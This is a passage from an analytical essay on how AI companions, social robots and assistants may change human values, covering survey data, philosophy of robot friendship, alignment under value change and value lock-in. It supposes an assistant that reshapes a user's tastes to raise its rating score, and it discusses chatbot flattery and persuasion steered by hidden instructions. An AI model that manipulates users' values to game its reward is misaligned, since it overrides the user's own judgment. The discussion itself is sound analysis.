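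This is good evidence that AI changes behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues did not set out to measure values. Their result does suggest looking for a change in the norm that colleagues and friends expect one another to help with small things, such as reading over a letter. If people stop asking for this help, they might come to regard such a request as an imposition, just as employers came to expect quick replies because of email. To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think they owe a colleague who wants help, and ask again some years later.

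### AI companions

Companionship seems to be the use of AI most likely to affect what people think about friendship and love, but estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the definition. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship as medium than as high or low.

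The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users", a group that includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the previous six months. Only a fifth of these users had turned to AI when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Thirty-one percent considered their AI a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The two sets of figures are compatible, because someone who confides in a chatbot once a month may use it for work every day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls AI companionship "still niche", but it also cites experts who expect 30% of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2040.

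Much of the research on companions is about loneliness. The young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they cannot tell which caused which. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of a chatbot and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

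None of this shows what people value. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every night may still think it is a poor substitute for a human friend.

The reaction to a change in Replika, a companion app, is better evidence about moral attitudes. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, blocked erotic role-play, shortly after the Italian data protection authority acted against the app. Many users said that their companion had become cold or was no longer the same person. Some grieved, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. The following month Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before the change. Many users were angry as well as sad. They thought the company had wronged them, and some thought it had wronged the companion. Hardly anyone makes such moral judgments about a spreadsheet update. Still, people who post on a forum for a companion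 app are among its most attached users, and they may not have influenced what anyone else thinks.

### What people find acceptable

Some surveys ask about norms directly. For *How the World Lives with AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries during 2025. It found that 54% considered AI companions acceptable for the lonely, but only 17% considered AI romantic partners acceptable, and 11% would consider such a relationship. Views about children were much stricter, with 73% in favor of actively discouraging them from becoming attached to AI. Yet parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions themselves (55% versus 42%). People seem to see AI companionship as something adults may turn to but children should be kept away from.

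In a July 2026 YouGov survey of 1,882 Britons, 30% regarded romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot as cheating, according to Global Dating Insights. 47% said the same about engaging with creators on OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual content. The 30% are applying an old norm against infidelity to a new case, much as people applied privacy norms to Google Glass.

Younger people tend to be more favourable towards AI romance. According to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), almost half of young adults in six large economies thought that AI romance would make people happier over the next decade by giving them emotional support, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over. This gap could be an early sign of changing norms if young people keep their views as they age, but it could also reflect their stage of life, and we cannot tell which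 from a single survey. Respondents may also expect AI romance to make people happier without approving of it.

These surveys cannot be combined to show a trend, because that would require asking similar people the same question several times. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024) reports that 10% of Americans under 40 were open to having an AI friend. This is a useful baseline, but it cannot be compared with the 54% above, because being open to having an AI friend is a much stronger commitment than accepting that a lonely stranger has one.

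Gallup runs the kind of repeated survey needed to track changes in moral values. *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports on its poll, which has asked Americans every year since 2001 which behaviours are morally acceptable. The 20 behaviours in the report include cloning animals, but none concerns AI. Acceptance of cloning animals held fairly steady for most of the period and has now fallen to 27%, the lowest on record. So people do not always come to accept a technology over time, even though its promoters often predict that they will. Cloning may be a poor guide to AI, however, because few Americans have knowingly met a cloned animal, while many talk to chatbots every day. Acceptance of birth control also fell to a record low, 83%, although no new contraceptive explains the change. Even a clear trend in attitudes to AI friendship would therefore not be enough to show that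 AI had caused it.

Opinions of AI can also worsen as its use spreads. In another Gallup survey, the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and from 36% to 47% among those aged 18 to 29. Familiarity with AI rose in every age group over the same period.

Whether people hide their use of AI romantic companions may be a better clue to the current norm against it than opinion polls. *Secret Soulmates*, a report from Brigham Young University, the Institute for Family Studies and the Wheatley Institute, covers 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. One in seven regularly used an AI romantic companion, and many hid it from their partner. People generally hide what they expect others to condemn, so the norm probably still has some force. But it could be weaker than it looks if many people privately see little wrong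 with AI romance and the norm persists only because they overestimate how much others disapprove, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

### Can a robot be a friend?

Philosophers have argued about whether these attitudes would be mistaken, mostly in connection with social robots, which are robots built to interact with people. Danaher and Sætra, who wrote the taxonomy of six mechanisms, have each written about this question and reached different conclusions.

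Danaher defends the idea of robot friends in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019). He starts from Aristotle's highest kind of friendship, in which friends wish each other well for their own sake. This is usually thought to require that friends share values, are honest about who they are, are roughly equal and interact in many areas of life. Critics say that a robot can only pretend to wish anyone well. Danaher replies that nobody has direct access to a human friend's mind either. People infer goodwill from how a friend behaves over time, and they would have the same grounds to infer it from a robot that behaved as consistently. He regards equality and varied interaction as matters of degree, and argues that human friendships often lack them too and that better robots might achieve them. Even if these arguments fail, he says, a robot can still be a useful or pleasant companion,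 as many human friends are, and it could support friendships between people.

The weak point is the inference from behaviour. A person's kindness is evidence of goodwill partly because there is often no other good explanation for it. A companion robot's kindness has an obvious alternative explanation, since a company designed it to keep customers. A respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center said of chatbots that AI is good at making people feel cared for because "that's what it is paid to do". Danaher could answer that evolution and upbringing also shaped human kindness for reasons other than goodwill. That answer has some force, but Luka changed its companions' personalities overnight, which evolution and upbringing cannot do to a friend.

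Sætra is more worried about what robots will do to love. In *Loving Robots Changing Love* (2022), he uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's term "deficiency-love" for love that arises from a person's own needs, as opposed to love of someone else for who they are. A robot that exists to satisfy its owner suits the first kind and gives the owner little occasion for the second. Sætra worries that people who get used to deficiency-love may come to understand love in general that way and expect the same service from human partners.

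Danaher's claim is about what friendship requires, so survey data cannot refute it. Sætra's claim is partly a prediction, which researchers could test by following people who take up AI partners and asking them over several years how much inconvenience people should accept for someone they love. AI companion users do not yet agree on whether to call their AI a friend. In the American survey, 31% did, 53% said it was not one, and 15% said it was "more complicated than that". The last group may lack a suitable concept, just as doctors did when they first saw ventilated patients without brain activity.

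### Robots in care homes

Care for the elderly is the best place to look for the effects of social robots on norms, because care homes have used them for years. Most trials in these homes measure well-being. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017), for example, compared Paro, a robotic seal, with the same robot switched off and with ordinary care, among 415 people with dementia in Australia. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. This does not show whether relatives or staff have changed their minds about what they owe the residents.

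For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home that was trying out a lifting machine, the robot seal Paro and the humanoid robot Pepper. Staff gave up the lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they preferred to spend with residents. One resident became so attached to Paro that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, so staff had to look after that relationship as well. The existing norm that care means personal attention was strong enough to make staff reject one of the machines. A single home cannot show what would happen with better robots or fewer staff. A shortage of carers could make people accept robot care long before they think it is good, and a survey would have difficulty separating acceptance from approval.

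### Losing the practice

People could also keep all their values and become worse at acting on them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she holds that people become kind or brave largely through repeated practice in situations where they can see the results of what they do. Someone who cares for a sick parent learns, partly through mistakes, when to help and when to hold back. If a machine takes over the practice, people lose these chances to learn. Industrial machines deskilled many craftsmen in this way, but factories could still supply goods such as shoes. Nothing similar can supply good judgment about how to treat people, because citizens need that judgment in every part of life, including decisions about which machines to use.

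Vallor does not think moral deskilling is inevitable. A robot that did the heavy lifting could morally upskill a tired carer by leaving them with more patience for the person. But in the nursing home Wright studied, robots took carers' time away from the person. The same robot might have either effect, depending on how a home uses it.

In her book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), Vallor asks what kind of character people need when they cannot foresee how technology will affect their lives. Fixed rules are of limited use then, so she draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe twelve "technomoral virtues". They include familiar traits such as honesty, courage, care and self-control, adapted to new conditions, and a general practical wisdom that joins them. Vallor recommends these virtues because they would help people deal well with technomoral change, and she does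 not claim that technology is producing them.

Chatbots have made Vallor's argument more pressing, because they can take over the thinking as well as the work. Of the American companion users, 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which are the situations in which she thinks moral skill develops. About half said AI helps them handle social situations. They may be learning from it as they would from a wise friend, or they may be getting through each quarrel without getting better at handling the next. Flattery would make learning less likely, and 35% said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 44.5% of people felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. If moral inquiry begins in uncertainty, as Nickel and colleagues argue, AI that makes people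 more certain could leave them with less reason to inquire. However, these are self-reports about beliefs in general, and some of the added certainty may be justified.

A direct test would have to measure how people perform without AI. In one such test of a technical skill, doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in about 28% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI assistance, and in about 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. To test moral skill, researchers could randomly assign people to handle their conflicts with or without a chatbot for several months, then see how well they handle a new conflict alone. None of the experiments described here did this. Researchers would also need to agree on what handling a conflict well means, and could not rely on the participants' own view, since months with a chatbot might have changed that too.

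## What should AI be aligned with if it changes the values it serves?

Aligning an AI system means making it act in accordance with human intentions or values. Developers usually treat those values as given. They collect people's judgments of a system's answers, train the system on those judgments and release it. But if using the system changes what people value, the judgments it was trained on may no longer reflect their values.

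Suppose a woman can spend her evenings playing in an amateur orchestra or playing an online game. She values the orchestra at 6 and the game at 4, so she goes to rehearsals. Over several months, her AI assistant could change her tastes so that she values the orchestra at 3 and the game at 9. She would then play the game instead. Whether this is a gain depends on whether we measure it by her old values or her new ones.

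| Values used to compare | She keeps her tastes and plays in the orchestra | Her tastes change and she plays the game |
|---|---|---|
| Her present values | 6 | 4 |
| Her later values | 3 | 9 |
| Whatever she values at the time | 6 | 9 |

Telling the assistant to maximize her satisfaction does not help, because that leaves open which row to use. A system that learns from users' ratings in effect uses the bottom row, so it can improve its score by changing the user. Always using the top row would prevent this but also rule out changes she might later be grateful for. The numbers could be the same if A were gambling and B were learning the piano.

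*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a compromise by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that people should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Leaving the past aside, let *p* be the weight of the woman's later self. The orchestra is worth 6 − 3*p* and the game 4 + 5*p*, so the game is worth more when *p* is above a quarter. This compromise may be sensible for someone planning her own life, but here the later self exists only if the assistant changes her, so the assistant could override the present user's values by turning her into someone who agrees with it.

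### Legitimate and authentic changes

Some alignment researchers call this the value change problem and judge a change by how it comes about. On one account, a change in a person's values is legitimate to the degree that the person determines it. For example, the woman might read about the game, try it for a week and find that she prefers it. If the assistant instead stopped mentioning rehearsals and suggested the game every evening, her later enthusiasm would not justify what it did.

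A system can also fail by preventing legitimate changes in values. Software usually needs explicit goals, and people who adopt such a goal may stop asking why they wanted it. For example, a reader who counts the books she finishes may start to avoid long ones.

Self-determination is hard to judge in practice. In the Hong Kong persuasion experiment, the chatbot gave people arguments they could assess for themselves, but hidden instructions determined which side it argued for. Human influence is often no better. Governments have stirred up nationalism for their own purposes, and employers benefit when people value professional success. If legitimacy required freedom from all such influence, few values would qualify. The criterion is therefore more useful for comparing ways of influencing people than for classifying each one as legitimate or illegitimate.

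In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) worry about value changes that people do not notice. They argue that using AI can alter someone's values in a way that alienates them from their practical identity, roughly the commitments by which they understand who they are. They see a particular risk for people outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") societies, because language models tend to reflect American cultural values.

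They are replying to Aboodi, who objects that such shifts are a problem only when they result from manipulation, and that the concern with authenticity is peculiar to WEIRD cultures. The first objection seems too strong. If a chatbot trained mostly on American text gradually changes how a user in Jakarta thinks about her duties to her parents, she may have a complaint even though nobody intended the change. The second is more convincing, but she could make much the same complaint without mentioning authenticity, by saying the chatbot had displaced her community's values. A bigger difficulty is that a thorough change may leave nobody to complain. If alienation is something a person has to feel, the woman who now values the game at 9 isn't alienated.

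### Following values as they change

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, worry that an assistant will hold back changes in its user's values. Their mathematical model has three parts: the user's values, the assistant's estimate of those values, and the values that would suit current social conditions. As conditions change, the user learns from experience, and her values move towards those that suit the new conditions. The assistant updates its estimate with a delay, so its influence pulls her back towards what she used to value.

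If conditions change at a constant speed *v*, a single user's values end up behind them by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

where *w* is how fast she learns from experience, *α* is the strength of the assistant's influence and *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of her. Without the assistant's influence, she would trail by *v* / *w*. By default, the model sets *α* and *λ* both to 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. Updating faster reduces the harm, but any constant influence does some.

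The user may not notice, because in the model she keeps using the assistant as long as its picture of her values is accurate, and the picture and her values can fall behind together. Flattery makes a mismatch harder to detect. If institutions also follow the population's values, they slow down too, which Tomašev and colleagues call "double stagnation".

The proposed remedy is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant's influence weakens when the user's values are far from those that suit current conditions and recovers once her values have adapted. In a simulation of a sudden social shock, this allowed the user to move away from her outdated values, and it worked better when the assistant also updated its model of her more quickly.

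But the model partly assumes its conclusion. It measures people's welfare by how well their values, and their assistant's picture of those values, fit current conditions, so anything that delays adaptation counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that an assistant anchored to older values might then protect people. Their model cannot distinguish these changes from beneficial ones. Adaptive alignment also requires someone to decide which values suit current conditions, and that person would in effect choose the row of the table.

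### Designing for values that will change

On van de Poel's account, a technology embodies a value if its designers built it for that value and, as a result, using it properly promotes the value. A sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that, and a badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because using it does not promote well-being. An AI system also includes people, institutions, software agents and the coded rules that govern those agents. The system can embody a value even if designers built only some of these parts for that value.

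Unlike a dike, an AI system can adapt, so it may stop promoting a value it once embodied. Van de Poel calls this "disembodying" the value. An AI system that fits a society's values can therefore stop fitting them if either the system or the values change.

The account has trouble with unintended effects. A recommender system may regularly trap people in echo chambers, but on this account it does not embody that harm if its designers never intended it. Van de Poel answers that once a harm occurs systematically, designers have a duty to redesign the system. The same duty would apply to a company whose assistant keeps changing users' tastes by accident.

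Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, distinguish five kinds of value change that designers may face:

- A new value emerges, as sustainability did.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology, as health did to wind turbines when their noise disturbed people living nearby.
- Priorities change. Car designers once concentrated on protecting the people inside, and now pay more attention to pedestrians and cyclists.
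- A value changes its meaning, as when privacy came to be more about data than about having a room of one's own.
- The practical requirements change. When the European Union outlawed battery cages, farmers had to house hens differently, whether or not anyone had come to care more about animal welfare.

They recommend designs that people can alter later, such as an app with adjustable settings, designs that people can use in several ways, such as a thermostat that they can set by hand, and designs that remain acceptable under different sets of values. For this last kind, which they call "value robustness", they suggest choosing the design with the best average score across several sets of values. But a design with a high average can still fail badly under one set. A design that scores 10, 10 and 1 under three sets of values has a higher average than one that scores 6 under all of them, yet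 it is almost useless to people who hold the third set. A minimum score for every set would better fit their aim of a design that is "good enough" under each.

In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, Van de Poel (2023) proposes what he calls meta-values, which restrict how an AI system may change over time. They include reversibility, transparency and accountability. He says designers should build them in so that the system cannot remove them, for example by having it save earlier versions of itself. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm, because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and is more likely to change.

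Reversibility lets developers undo changes to an AI system, but not the changes the system has caused in its users. Going back to last year's version of the assistant would not restore the woman's love of the orchestra, and she might not want it back. Van de Poel accepts that developers cannot make every consequence of AI reversible. His meta-values therefore protect better against changes in the system than against changes in the people who use it.

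He also wants designers to leave people room to intervene in a system and use it in their own way, partly so that future users can adapt it to their values. He concedes that this makes misuse easier, but says that designers should decide case by case and that some misuse may be acceptable. He approves of chain saws that run only while the user presses both a safety switch and the handle, because he thinks the added safety justifies the loss of freedom.

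It also matters who gets to adjust an AI assistant. A company can usually adjust it far more than its users can, and may profit from changing what they want. One reasonable rule would let users freely change settings that mainly affect themselves, but require a public record and outside review when a company changes what its assistant encourages in millions of people. Van de Poel's demands for transparency and accountability support such a rule, although he does not propose it.

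### Could AI lock in one set of values?

Value lock-in occurs when one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time. The philosopher William MacAskill and others have warned that advanced AI could cause it. No regime has yet fixed its values permanently, because rulers die, their successors disagree, soldiers refuse orders and rivals win wars. AI could weaken all these obstacles. Software can be copied with its goals intact, and capable machines could do the work that rulers now need willing people to do.

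This argument assumes that one group gains control over its rivals and that its AI systems keep the same goals through many generations. The second assumption creates a dilemma for alignment research. Methods that reliably give AI the values its developers want would also make lock-in easier, but systems that tend to lose the values designed into them would be bad at preserving anyone's values.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how lock-in could happen without a ruler. In their model, many people try to estimate an unknown quantity, using their own observations and what a chatbot tells them. The chatbot learns from the same people. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice and become too confident. The chatbot then learns these more confident opinions and repeats them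 to everyone.

Whether the group finds the truth depends on the product of the number of users, how much the chatbot trusts each user, and how much each user trusts the chatbot. A trust of 1 means considering the other's belief as reliable as one's own. If the product is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss the truth. With 100 users and trust of 0.2 in both directions, the product is 4, so the group locks in a false belief. If trust drops to 0.05 in both directions, the product is 0.25 and the group finds the truth.

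This model leaves out conversations between users, fact-checking, and anything the chatbot learns from other sources. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust a source less when it speaks for a larger group. In addition, the model is about a quantity with a correct answer. A society's values could converge in a similar way, but whether they would converge on something false depends on whether there are moral truths.

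Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The debates came from Reddit, including one about whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. Opinions were divided at first, but after 200 rounds they clustered near one extreme. This is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence from anywhere else.

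The real-world data come from WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and ChatGPT models. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political or religious concepts in users' messages, which fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. They also looked for sudden bends in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

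Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain what caused the drops. The measure is also only an indirect indicator of values, because a person who stops asking ChatGPT about religion may believe exactly what they believed before.

Chatbots' advice may also favour keeping things as they are. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave six chatbots two versions of policy dilemmas, one in which a plan was new and one in which the plan already existed. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the chatbots recommended the plan about 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% when it was new. In one dilemma, a chatbot advised against pausing wind turbines during bird migration, but advised keeping the pause when it was already policy. The researchers found no clear status quo bias in advice about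 recipes or home heating.

This is good evidence of a bias towards existing policies, but such a bias does not favour any particular values. The chatbot would have defended the birds or the electricity, depending on which policy was already in place. The bias could slow a reform and then help to protect it once it had passed. Some caution about repeal may be reasonable, because changing a policy has downsides. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for something new. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a related finding, that language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

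Chatbots can also favour current opinion over current policy. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models' choices reflected public debate, which gives far more attention to housing and youth unemployment than to pensions and healthcare.

On the other hand, there is evidence that AI unsettles beliefs and norms. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. It is also unclear how older norms of friendship and fidelity apply to AI companions, as the anger of Replika's users showed.

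But AI could unsettle individuals and still make a society more uniform by moving many people towards the same views. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the responses of language models. Besides counting how many people change their minds, researchers trying to detect lock-in would have to measure how much people's values differ and whether those values still change in response to new evidence.

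### Is continued change better than stability?

Van de Poel distinguishes four verdicts on a change in what people value. The change can be moral progress, if it brings their values closer to the right ones, or regress, if it takes them further away. It can also be morally neutral, or we may be too uncertain about what is right to judge it. Uncertainty is especially likely with new technology, because people lack experience with the situations it creates.

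Moral realists hold that what is good does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. For them, locking in a society's values would be a disaster if those values were wrong, and might be welcome if they were right. Since no society can be sure that it has everything right, realists have a reason to keep values open to revision.

Other philosophers ground values in desires, so that values can change when desires do. On a simple version of this view, lock-in is hard to object to, because a population that AI had made content with its values would have what it wanted. Most of these philosophers therefore appeal to more considered desires, such as what people would want if they were fully informed, or what they want to want. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that desire. Considered desires give a reason to object if the woman in the example would rather not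 become someone who prefers the game, but an assistant might change that desire too.

The philosopher Graham Oddie considers another refinement, in which people who care about each other adjust their desires until they all want the same things. He shows that this can go badly wrong if one of them is an egoist, because everyone else may end up wanting what the egoist wants. A company could be in the egoist's position if its AI assistant always served the company's goals while users adapted to the assistant.

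Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is valuable, which people can justifiably change when they gain new information or experience. In his view, the contraceptive pill changed what people accepted, but not what was really acceptable. On this account, the important thing is that people can still discover they were wrong, and change is no better in itself than stability.

Openness to revision is risky because a society that can revise any of its values could bring back slavery. Few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery, but societies that practised it were often just as confident in their own values, and their descendants are glad that those values did not become permanent. Constitutions offer a compromise by allowing only large majorities to remove basic rights, which makes repeal difficult but leaves people free to argue for it. An AI system could similarly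 refuse to help anyone enslave another person while still discussing whether practices that people now accept deserve the same condemnation.
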